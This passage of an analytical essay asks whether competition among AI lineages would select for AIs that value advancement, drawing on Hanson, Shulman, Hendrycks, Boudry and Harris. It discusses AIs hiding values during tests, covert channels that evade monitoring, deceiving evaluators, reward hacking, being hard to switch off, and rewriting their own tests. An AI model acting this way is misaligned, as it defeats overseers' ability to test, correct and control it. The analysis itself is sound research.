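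Others expect competition to be much harsher. Bostrom has described futures in which it keeps producing complex and intelligent organisation while gradually eliminating every kind of being that people care about. The most detailed model is from Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. Colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up its resources, and launch "seeds" towards other oases. Whoever arrives first keeps the oasis. Hanson's argument about the leading edge of this wave goes roughly as follows:

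1. Suppose colonists at the leading edge can keep up with it while also growing in number.
2. Then some of them could accept slower growth in number and move forward a little faster.
3. If these colonists don't die out, their descendants will pull ahead and become the new leading edge.
4. So the leading edge is stable only when nobody can do this any more. At that point it moves at the highest speed colonists can sustain, and on average just one of the seeds from each oasis founds a new colony.

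Colonists who use resources for anything other than speed fall behind, because those resources could have made them faster. Hanson's essay *The Great Filter* lists the losers as those who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate.

Ten years later, though, Hanson left much more room for other values. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) argues that a lineage can stay competitive at the leading edge while diverting a tiny fraction of its resources to colonists who stay put at oases far behind it. Competition selects against this "only weakly". Hanson assumes that defending an oasis takes far fewer resources than conquering one, so the settlers keep what they have. What happens in a region long after the colonization wave has passed then depends mainly on which settlers the wave left there, and Hanson thinks their ways of life could be somewhat arbitrary.

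This is close to Shulman's view. In both accounts, competition determines how colonists behave while there is still something to compete for, but has much less effect on what they do with what they win.

Hanson also assumes that after a million years, technology has almost stopped improving and everybody has much the same technology. He gives his whole set of assumptions at least a 5 per cent chance of fitting at least 5 per cent of our descendants. In that world the winners are faster than the losers, but no more advanced. A colonist that valued advancement would want something it could no longer get. So the model is good evidence about what competition does to values in general, but it is not evidence for Land's candidate.

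### Spending that can wait

Shulman's argument requires the Eudaimonians to behave almost exactly like Locusts. An AI's final goal might affect its behavior in several ways more than the argument allows, starting with when it spends its resources.

Suppose one lineage reinvests everything and doubles in size each generation. A rival that starts at the same size spends 5 per cent of its resources on paperclips and reinvests the rest, so it grows by a factor of 1.9. After *n* generations, the rival is 0.95 to the power *n* times the size of the first lineage. That is about 60 per cent after ten generations and 8 per cent after 50.

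A patient paperclip maximizer would reinvest everything during those 50 generations and tie with the first lineage. If both paperclip lineages then turned all their resources into paperclips, the patient one would end up with about 12 times as many, even counting those the other had made along the way.

Berglas overlooks the possibility that an AI could put off pursuing its goal. He imagines a group of superintelligences that make paperclips, one of which loses the goal through an error. Free of the overhead of making paperclips, it gradually displaces the others. This would happen if the others were making paperclips all the time, but if they had put it off, the one that lost the goal would have no overhead to escape.

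However, waiting has to be worthwhile for the AI. If resources double every generation, a paperclip maximizer should wait as long as it values the prospect of a paperclip one generation later more than half a paperclip now. An AI that was very impatient, or that expected to be destroyed soon, would use its resources early and fall behind. Hanson makes the related point that an agent may be happy to lose a race if it thinks winning would require sacrificing too much.

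The goal also has to be one that a lineage can postpone. A lineage can put off making paperclips, but one that wants all its members to have pleasant lives must give up some growth for that in every generation. So must one that refuses to destroy inhabited planets or wants to avoid causing suffering as it grows. Competition would therefore select against concern for comfort and against moral restraint, which may be what worries Bostrom most. But it wouldn't favour advancement over paperclips, since an AI can pursue either without comfort or moral restraint.

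The waiting has to end at some point. In Shulman's example it ends because the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearer galaxies out of reach, and because he thinks the distances between stars make a settled system fairly easy to defend. If rivals could always seize the resources of anyone who stopped growing, a paperclip maximizer could never safely start making paperclips, so its continued desire for them would have no effect.

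### Checking that can't wait

An AI that wants paperclips can delay making them, but before it builds a successor it has to make sure the successor will want them too, because one that has lost the goal will see no reason to restore it later. Under the *p* × *k* rule, a paperclip maximizer should refuse some successors that would be good at multiplying, and it has a reason to spend time raising *p* before it builds any successor.

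Even a short delay can leave a lineage far behind. Suppose a lineage that builds without checking doubles in size every 30 days, while a careful one spends an extra day examining each successor and so doubles every 31. After five years, the careful lineage is only about a quarter the size of the other.

Competition can act on this difference in behaviour, but it favours indifference to what successors want. An AI that valued only advancement would share some of this indifference, and might accept a smarter successor that wanted to collect stamps. That successor's fast growth would count towards the lineage, but the lineage would have lost the value that made it grow quickly.

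To keep its own value in the lineage, the AI would have to check its successors just as a paperclip maximizer does, and would lose the same day in every generation. It might get by with a less thorough check, since many successors with other goals would still advance as a means to those goals. But there would then be less reason to expect its value to last.

### A tenth of a per cent

A paperclip maximizer also has to work out what "paperclip" means whenever its picture of the world changes. Suppose this work reduces its growth by 0.1 per cent in every generation, while its rival loses no growth. This assumption favours Land's side, because the rival would have similar trouble with "intelligence".

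After 100 generations, the burdened lineage is still 90 per cent as large as its rival. If both roughly double each generation, each is also about 10³⁰ times its original size. A lineage that began with one kilogram of computers would by then have more than half the mass of the Sun. It would run out of material long before such a small disadvantage determined which lineage prevailed.

The number of generations therefore matters as much as the size of the disadvantage. *Space races* makes this point about Hanson's model, in which colonists travel short distances at a time, so there are many generations and evolution has a lot of influence. If colonists made a few very long trips instead, there would be few generations and evolution would have less influence, though the paper allows that competition within the species could still change its strategy.

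A lineage can also go through generations without growing. Once all the computers are in use, AIs might keep replacing one another on the same machines. A disadvantage of 0.1 per cent per generation would then halve a lineage's size relative to its rival's in about 700 generations, or 58 years at one generation a month, and would almost eliminate the lineage within a thousand years. So the disadvantage could matter in a long competition over a fixed stock of computers that nobody could hold securely.

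But the disadvantage would have to recur throughout that time. An AI has to translate its goal again when it learns something that upsets its concepts, and such discoveries may become rarer as a lineage approaches one of the ceilings that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes. A lineage stuck at such a ceiling might translate its goal once more and then keep it unchanged for thousands of generations.

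### Buying more intelligence than pays

In the argument so far, an AI that values advancement as an end has, at best, avoided some disadvantages that other AIs have. It may also put more resources into gaining intelligence than the added intelligence is worth, which is a disadvantage of its own.

Suppose an improvement to a successor uses a tenth of a lineage's resources and permanently raises its growth factor from 2 to 2.1. By the third generation, the lineage is larger than it would have been without the improvement. A second improvement also uses a tenth but raises the growth factor by only 0.01 per cent, so the lineage needs more than a thousand generations to make up for the resources used.

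An AI that wanted intelligence as a means to growth would make the first improvement and skip the second. An AI that valued advancement highly enough would make both and look for more. If it made the second kind of improvement in every generation, its lineage would be about 0.6 per cent of its rival's size after 50 generations. The small gains would add up, and the lineage would overtake its rival after about 2,100 generations if both could keep growing, but there would be nothing left to grow into by then.

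Competition can reward quality over quantity. In Hanson's model, seeds have to get through dust and other hazards between oases. Doubling a seed's penetration is like halving the distance, so if one plain seed in a trillion survives the journey, about one in a million survives with twice the penetration, and one in a thousand with four times. A thousand of the best seeds then produce as many survivors as a trillion plain ones, so colonists should put a lot of their resources into making seeds tougher. But they do so because tougher seeds start more colonies. A colonist that valued toughness for its own sake would keep making its seeds tougher even after the loss in numbers outweighed the gain in survival.

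The other candidates have the same defect. An AI that valued having many successors might launch them too early, whereas Hanson's fastest colonists wait until growth at their own oasis slows. An AI that valued owning computers might hoard them instead of using them to get more. Hutter's winners would lose to an AI that treated computers purely as an investment. In competitive terms, the only end that never leads to a bad investment is the long-run growth of the lineage itself. But a patient AI with some other goal can pursue that growth just as accurately as a means to it.

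An AI that valued advancement could be patient too. It could skip the second improvement, let its lineage grow, and use the resources it gained to become more intelligent once nobody could take them away. It would then do as well as the patient paperclip maximizer, so valuing advancement would neither help nor hurt it.

### Why animals want food

Evolution produced many creatures that want things for their own sake, which may seem odd if wanting a thing as a means is so effective. A hungry mouse wants food, but it can't reason that eating will help it to raise more young. Mice that wanted food still left more offspring than mice that didn't.

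A mouse that wants food for its own sake doesn't need to understand how eating helps it have offspring. That connection is too long and complicated for the mouse to work out, but it has been reliable enough that a simple desire for food was sufficient. When the connection breaks down, the desire no longer helps the animal reproduce. Our taste for sugar, for example, was more useful when sugar was scarce.

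This is the best case for Land's claim that means turn into ends, but it depends on the animal's lack of foresight. A paperclip maximizer that understands what electricity is for doesn't need to hunger for it. It will get electricity when that helps it make paperclips and stop when it doesn't, which works better than hunger would.

No real AI can foresee everything, just as chess programs can't follow every line to the end of the game. Many chess programs have assigned points to pieces, with a queen worth about nine pawns, and favoured positions with more points. But such a program will sacrifice its queen if it calculates that this leads to checkmate. It uses the points where its calculation runs out, so it depends on them less the further ahead it can calculate. An AI with limited foresight could similarly put a high value on intelligence in situations it couldn't analyse, without valuing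 intelligence for its own sake.

Foresight may be weakest in research. People studied prime numbers for more than two thousand years before anybody used them to encrypt messages. An AI that was simply curious about numbers would have kept studying them long after one that pursued only research with a foreseeable use had stopped. Choosing a promising successor also seems hard. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, an agent's own score only weakly predicted how good its descendants would become.

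So curiosity could beat planning if the planners kept underestimating what research would bring. But a planner can also learn from the history of prime numbers. It can set aside part of its budget for research with no obvious use, and reduce that part if that research stops bringing unexpected benefits. The curious AI can win only if its rivals never learn this, or if working out the right budget uses more of their resources than it saves.

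Competition might also produce a fixed habit, which is simpler than either. Hanson considers the possibility that colonists pass on a habit such as launching seeds a certain time after landing, with little tendency to adjust it to local conditions. An AI lineage could likewise have a habit of spending a fifth of its resources on better successors. If a fifth happened to be about right, the lineage would do well, whether or not any of its members wanted advancement in either sense.

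AIs that get their motives from training are in some ways more like the mouse than like an ideal planner. If developers rewarded a research agent each time it made the next model more capable, the agent might come to value that improvement, much as Salib's imaginary AI came to value bending metal. Advancement could then become an end early in a chain of AIs, before any of them planned far ahead. But that value would have come from the developers' rewards, and it would still have to survive competition with AIs that planned better.

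### What a redesigned successor inherits

Competition can spread a value only if successors inherit it. Hanson says his analysis holds only if the colonists' personalities are stable enough across generations, and if there are enough generations and enough variety among the colonists.

Shulman thinks machines could easily meet the first condition. A computer can correct errors by comparing several copies of the same information, so harmful mutations should be many orders of magnitude rarer than in living things. This is convincing for probes that copy themselves, but much less so for AIs that redesign their successors, because a perfect record of what the builder wanted doesn't ensure that a new kind of mind will want it too. So the lineages that could preserve their values most reliably are those that have stopped advancing.

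Imperfect inheritance can outweigh a considerable advantage in growth. Suppose AIs that value advancement multiply by 2.1 in each generation and all others by 2, but a tenth of the first group's successors want something else, and a hundredth of the other group's successors value advancement. In the long run, AIs that value advancement make up about 14 per cent of the population. They would make up 9 per cent without any advantage in growth, so competition accounts for only five percentage points.

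If only one in a thousand of their successors lost the value, the same growth advantage would bring them to 98 per cent. The outcome depends far more on how reliably AIs pass on the value than on how much it helps them multiply. To pass it on reliably, they have to check their successors, which takes time and could use up the whole advantage.

Redesign could also push values in one direction. Berglas compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point. The pencil may stay up for a long time, but the slightest disturbance will eventually tip it over, and it will never stand up again by itself. If AIs often lost complicated goals and hardly ever regained them, those goals would become rarer even without competition. But the fallen pencil represents an AI with no goal beyond existing. A desire for better successors is itself a fairly complicated goal, so AIs could lose it too.

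Berglas also suggests that AIs will be made of interchangeable parts that compete with each other. When somebody writes a better theorem prover, an AI replaces its old one, which in effect dies. He imagines three AIs, Alice, Bob and Carol, that share improved parts until they are practically the same AI running on five computers.

A paperclip maximizer would adopt a better theorem prover from an AI that valued advancement, but not that AI's final goal, because by the maximizer's standards no goal is better than making paperclips. Useful parts could therefore spread through the whole population without the values of the AIs that invented them. An AI that valued advancement might make the most discoveries and still gain no lasting lead from them, unless it kept them secret. Berglas expects that only AIs that are good at becoming more intelligent will remain. That may be right, but an AI can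 be good at becoming more intelligent without valuing it for its own sake.

### Where advancement as an end could win

AIs that value advancement as an end would do best if, over a long period, research kept yielding more than their rivals expected. Those rivals would also have to be poor at learning from this, or unable to copy the discoveries. Finally, the value would have to pass easily and reliably from builder to successor through every redesign. The first two conditions seem most likely early in a chain, when AIs have limited foresight and there is still a lot to discover. Reliable inheritance seems more likely late in the chain, after AIs have learned how to design their successors' values. By then, they may also plan so well that valuing advancement as an end no longer gives them an advantage.

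If technology has nearly stopped improving and unclaimed resources go to whoever arrives first, speed and growth matter most, as in Hanson's model. If all the computers already have owners, an AI has to be good at getting them from others and keeping them, which is closer to what Hutter describes. If copying takes hardly any skill and the materials are readily available, competition can favour the simplest thing that copies itself, as it did in Spiegelman's test tubes. In each of these cases, an AI with some other final goal could do as well as one that valued speed, computers or copying, provided it was patient and its goal could wait.

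All this assumes that an AI's rivals, and whoever gives it computers, respond only to what it does. They might also be able to examine what it wants. Someone who wished to fund advancement indefinitely would then have a reason to choose an AI that values advancement as an end over the patient paperclip maximizer, which will one day stop advancing and make paperclips, even if the two behaved identically until then. But people who could read an AI's goals that well might prefer to give their computers to one that shared their own goals.

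## Lineages that do not compete freely

Competition can determine what AIs value only if several lineages keep competing for many generations and nobody controls the result. But one lineage might win early and keep everything, several might agree to stop competing, and for now people decide which AIs have successors.

### A single winner

If one AI gets so far ahead that it takes control of all the computers, it becomes a singleton, an agent with no rival able to challenge it. It could then spend half its resources on paperclips without any other lineage gaining from it. Its own lineage could still change if errors got into its records or a successor turned out to want something else.

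In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a singleton could prevent such changes, and that institutions run by AIs could pursue the same goals for millions of years, perhaps even trillions. The method relies on copying, error correction and checking:

1. The singleton stores a full record of its goal in many places. The record could be a complete copy of an AI that has the goal.
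2. It regularly compares the copies and repairs any that differ from the rest.
3. It checks new AIs against the record before giving them any power. In an unfamiliar situation, it can run the stored AI and ask what the goal requires.

The first two steps are easy for computers. Suppose each bit in a stored copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year, independently of the other copies. If the singleton keeps seven copies and takes a majority vote on each bit every year, the result is wrong only when the same bit flips in at least four copies. A trillion-bit record would then gain one wrong bit about every 29 billion years.

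Checking successors is harder. Suppose one new design in a hundred has lost the goal, and the lineage goes through 1,200 generations in a century. Without checks, the chance that the lineage still has its goal at the end is about six in a million. If three checkers examine every design, and each independently misses a tenth of the bad ones, the chance rises to about 99 per cent. But if all three miss the same tenth, the second and third checkers add nothing, and the chance is only 30 per cent. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, a survey by Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), warns that using a different verifier doesn't ensure independence, because verifiers can share blind spots. Checkers from the same lineage would probably share them.

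A singleton's great advantage is time. Because it has no competitors, it can spend a century examining each successor, or decide that it is already intelligent enough and build no more.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* admits that an early singleton with a simple goal would count against its thesis, but argues that holding power forever is itself a demanding cognitive task. This is true, since a singleton has to foresee disasters, notice new rivals and catch bad successors, and a stupid one would probably fail. But this gives it a reason to want enough intelligence for the job, not intelligence as an end. Nor does the job necessarily keep getting harder. Natural threats such as asteroids and dying stars don't become more intelligent. Other minds might, but unless there are aliens, the singleton decides whether to create any. If it kept building smarter successors to protect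 its power, those successors would soon be the main threat to it.

The values of a singleton's lineage depend mostly on what the winner valued when it took control. It could have valued advancement, but that might be harder to lock in than the goal of making paperclips. A paperclip maximizer can stop making its successors more intelligent while its checkers still understand the AIs they examine, whereas a singleton that wants ever more intelligent successors has to keep approving minds that its existing checkers may not understand.

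There may never be a single winner. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects many AIs to become competent gradually, because companies, armies and individuals will want AIs adapted to their own needs. He adds that varied groups of AIs tend to make better decisions than a single AI and are less vulnerable to a shared fault. These are good reasons to expect many kinds of AI, but a singleton could also use many kinds to pursue one goal. His stronger point is that if AIs spread gradually, no single AI may get far enough ahead to take over.

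### Agreements among AIs

Several AIs could also end the competition by agreement. Suppose ten lineages of equal size agree to keep equal shares of the world's computers, but one secretly grows 1 per cent faster than the others in each generation. It would need about 220 generations, or 18 years at one generation a month, to become as large as the other nine combined, which gives them plenty of time to notice.

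A lineage that secretly built a much smarter successor would be more dangerous, because the successor might take the computers before anybody noticed, so the parties would have a reason to limit research as well as growth. An agreement that protected their various goals could therefore hold back advancement.

AIs might be quite good at reaching agreements, including ones that people would not approve of. Gong and colleagues describe work in which agents developed covert channels of communication through repeated feedback on their tasks, although their models never changed. These channels let them leak confidential information despite explicit restrictions and monitoring of their messages. This is much less than a treaty between lineages, but it suggests that people might not notice if AIs coordinated.

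Hendrycks thinks AIs would have more reason to cooperate with one another than with people, who would eventually have little to offer in return. He also notes that when groups compete, selection can favour kindness within a group and viciousness towards outsiders. An agreement that covered only some lineages might therefore replace competition between lineages with competition between blocs. Selection would then continue among fewer competitors.

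The parties would also have to decide how to combine their goals. Hendrycks discusses handling people's moral disagreements through a simulated parliament, in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. The delegates can trade because they care about different things. AIs could do something similar. One that wanted paperclips might take most of the metal, while one that valued advancement took most of the research time. Both values would survive, even if one would have lost in open competition.

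Hutter expects competition to fill a virtual society with AIs that want resources, but he also considers a tightly regulated society. Whoever runs a virtual world can enforce rules more strictly than any government, for example by limiting each AI's computing power and refusing to run unauthorised copies. The AIs might still want resources just as much, but this desire would no longer bring them more successors, because the rules would determine which lineages grew. If the regulator gave more computing power to better designs, the society would advance because the regulator wanted it to.

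### Whether developers are breeders

AI developers are in much the same position as that regulator. They decide which models to train further, copy and sell. Hendrycks argues that competition among developers would nevertheless fill the world with selfish AIs:

1. Evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
2. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise shape AIs.
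3. So the most influential AIs will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's version of the usual three conditions for selection. One of them, inheritance, which Hendrycks calls retention, requires only that each version resemble the last. Developers meet it even when they train a model from scratch, as long as they reuse old data or methods. They can also take ideas from a competitor. Hendrycks gives an example from ordinary software: Microsoft replaced Internet Explorer with a browser based on the same technology as its rival Chrome.

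By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends this. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it, the second AI has more options and will do better whenever it can break the law safely. The second company then gains customers, and other companies copy its design. As months pass without an obvious mistake, people check the AI's work less often and give it vaguer tasks, more money and more authority.

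Hendrycks suggests that being useful, appearing useful, being hard to switch off, and gaining power might help many different AIs to spread. Valuing advancement isn't among these traits, and an AI that is hard to switch off could hinder advancement by delaying the next generation. If a company can't remove an old model without disrupting its whole business, it may put off buying a better one.

He goes further with an idea he calls fitness convergence. Some AIs may be able to edit their own values, and a few might choose to value fitness directly. He expects these to outcompete the rest, until competitive AIs value almost nothing else. But a patient paperclip maximizer can pursue fitness just as well without editing its values, so fitness convergence has the same weakness as Land's argument about intelligence.

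According to Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, his 2025 paper with the philosopher Simon Friederich, *The Selfish Machine?*, is largely a response to Hendrycks. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they object that dog breeding meets them too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs, because people often kill aggressive ones or prevent them from breeding.

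Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. His conditions for natural selection cover any selection, including the kind that people direct. But the tendency towards selfishness that he takes from biology comes from blind selection, where no intelligent agent chooses who reproduces. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by that test AIs are still domesticated. For example, GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making altered copies of itself.

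A domesticated lineage of AIs could still be dangerous, because its traits depend on what its breeders want. Dog breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army might select the most lethal AIs.

Competition could still push breeders towards something none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich reply that commercial competition has coincided with greater safety in aviation, where passengers care about safety, regulators enforce standards, and an airline with a bad record can lose its business. They concede that AI has many more uses than aircraft and that its makers understand it less well. Another difference is that plane crashes are widely reported, whereas a customer may never find out that an AI misled them.

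The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs would pose a grave danger if they started "going feral", meaning copying themselves without supervision and competing for resources. In Quillette, Boudry treats selection as a better-established source of selfish creatures than instrumental convergence, which he thinks rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

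Boudry and Friederich also doubt that selection would be blind if AIs took over their own improvement, since superintelligent AIs would surely plan their own evolution. That seems right for a singleton but less convincing for a population of rivals, because each rival can plan its own successors without controlling what happens to the population, just as airlines plan and some still go bankrupt.

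### What developers now reward

Developers judge new models by their benchmark results, potential revenue and behaviour in safety tests. None of these directly rewards an AI for valuing advancement as an end. A benchmark measures whether the AI solves a problem, whatever its motive. A customer who pays for accounting wants the accounts done, and an AI that would rather work on its successor does that job worse. A safety test for unauthorised action should penalise an AI that tries to improve itself unasked.

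The most likely exception is AI research. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up on promising ideas too early, so a developer selecting for better research agents might favour ones that care more about the outcome. But an agent that persists with any task it is given would do just as well and be more useful for other work.

Developers could also unintentionally select for models that value advancement. Darwin described a similar process, which he called unconscious selection, in which people change a breed just by favouring certain animals. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of each model and keeps the one with the highest score. If scores follow a bell curve, the winner will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If valuing advancement correlates at only 0.1 with the score, the winner will also average about 0.15 standard deviations above the mean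 in that value. Over 20 generations this adds up to about 3 standard deviations, provided that successors fully inherit the value and new versions keep varying as much.

Nobody knows whether the correlation is 0.1, zero or negative. Gong and colleagues propose a way to measure how selection changes risk. A developer tests all the candidate updates, including the rejected ones, and compares the average risk before and after selection. In their example, two equally likely candidates take harmful actions 10 and 30 per cent of the time, for an average of 20 per cent. If the developer always chooses the second, selection raises the rate of harmful actions by ten percentage points. The same calculation would work for a taste for advancement if developers had a good test for it.

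Their survey also collects evidence that developers can pass on traits without choosing them. In some experiments, one model passed behavioural traits to another through data that did not openly express them. In others, hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into a model survived later safety training. Reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure, has led to wider misbehaviour in some training experiments. Gong and colleagues caution that such studies don't necessarily show risks building up over repeated rounds of self-improvement. But the studies do make it plausible that a successor could inherit a value that nobody meant its predecessor to have.

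### When the fittest AIs are not the most useful

People may not get what they want even if they keep full control over which AIs multiply. Harris examines this in his model of self-designing AIs. He lets *μ*(*f*) be the average utility to people of AIs with fitness *f*, and assumes that a population's utility is the sum of its members' contributions.

His main result on utility assumes that fitness has an upper limit, that every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing an unchanging, locked copy, and that *μ* changes without sudden jumps. The population's expected utility then converges to *μ* at the highest reachable fitness. So people eventually get the utility that the fittest AIs provide, which may be much less than the best AIs would provide.

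Suppose *μ*(*f*) = 2*f* − *f*², perhaps because people give the most computing power to AIs they find hard to stop using. AIs with a fitness of 1 are worth 1 on average, while those with a fitness of 2 are worth nothing on average. If 2 is the highest reachable fitness, selection will move the population past the most useful AIs to the worthless ones.

Harm from a few AIs can outweigh the good done by all the others. If one AI in a million does ten million units of harm and each of the others does one unit of good, the average is about −9. If the harm is bounded and comes only from AIs with low fitness, it fades as selection removes them, though some of it might be irreversible. Harris also considers unbounded harm, where a single AI of zero fitness counts as an infinite loss. Expected utility can then go to minus infinity even as almost the whole population approaches the highest fitness.

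The result also depends on fitness having an upper limit. Without one, failures can keep returning in large numbers and doing harm.

### Why selection can reward deception

Harris next supposes that people allocate computing power partly according to their own judgement, which an AI can manipulate. An AI's fitness is then the sum of what it gains from real capability and what it gains from deceiving the evaluators. He assumes that these two contributions can occur in any combination, and that successors inherit them independently.

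If the same conditions of locked copies and limited fitness hold, both contributions converge to their highest reachable values. Suppose capability can contribute at most 3 to fitness and deception at most 1. An honest AI of the highest capability multiplies by 3 per generation, while an equally capable and maximally deceptive AI multiplies by 4. After about 24 generations, the deceptive lineage has grown a thousand times as much as the honest one.

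Deception takes over in this model however little it contributes, but it takes much longer when it contributes less. If it can add only 0.01, the same thousandfold gain takes more than 2,000 generations, or over 170 years at one generation a month. Developers would have a long time to notice and change their tests, but Harris's model doesn't include that possibility or any penalty for getting caught.

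Boudry and Friederich think the usual argument about deception is close to circular, because an AI would hide its selfish motives only if it already had some. Harris's result doesn't depend on such motives. If people reward answers that sound right, an AI that tells them what they already believe will do well, even without planning to deceive them. Hendrycks makes the same point about AIs that know more than the people who judge them. Boudry and Friederich's better reply is that selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers ever selecting effectively against it.

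The same process could protect a desire for advancement. Suppose 98 per cent of AIs don't value advancement, 1 per cent value it openly, and 1 per cent value it but hide this during tests. If a test removes every AI that openly shows the value, the AIs that hide it will make up just over 1 per cent of those that remain. Hendrycks compares such AIs to people with predatory inclinations who behave well whenever they might be punished, and so pass those inclinations on to their children. If people stopped testing, the AIs that had hidden the value could act on it.

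### Objective tasks

Harris suggests allocating computing power according to performance on well-defined computational tasks, without human judgement, so that an AI gains nothing by charming or misleading an evaluator. He also thinks capping fitness may help, since his convergence results depend on an upper limit.

Hendrycks doesn't claim that this would make AIs safe, because objective tests are still open to reward hacking. He describes an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game by maximising its score. It went round in circles hitting the same three targets, crashed into other boats and caught fire. It never finished the course, but it outscored AIs that did. The AI had no human judge to deceive, but the score still rewarded the wrong behaviour.

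Much of what people want from an AI is also hard to turn into an objective task. A program can check a proof, but not whether a company's strategy is wise or whether a friend would have given the same advice. As long as customers choose which AIs to pay for, human judgement will affect which ones multiply, even if developers remove it from their own tests.

AIs could also come to run the tests. Gong and colleagues recommend that whoever proposes an update should not be able to approve it, and that any update to the testing procedure should need approval from an authority that the update can't change or replace. Without this separation, a lineage that valued advancement could rewrite the test to favour successors that shared the value. People might still own the computers, but they would no longer choose which AIs multiplied.

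Harris's upper limit would also stop selection from favouring advancement once AIs reached the maximum score. If developers made the tasks harder and raised the maximum whenever AIs reached it, selection would favour better designs again. The population would then advance as long as developers kept doing this and AIs kept finding better designs, whether or not any AI valued advancement.
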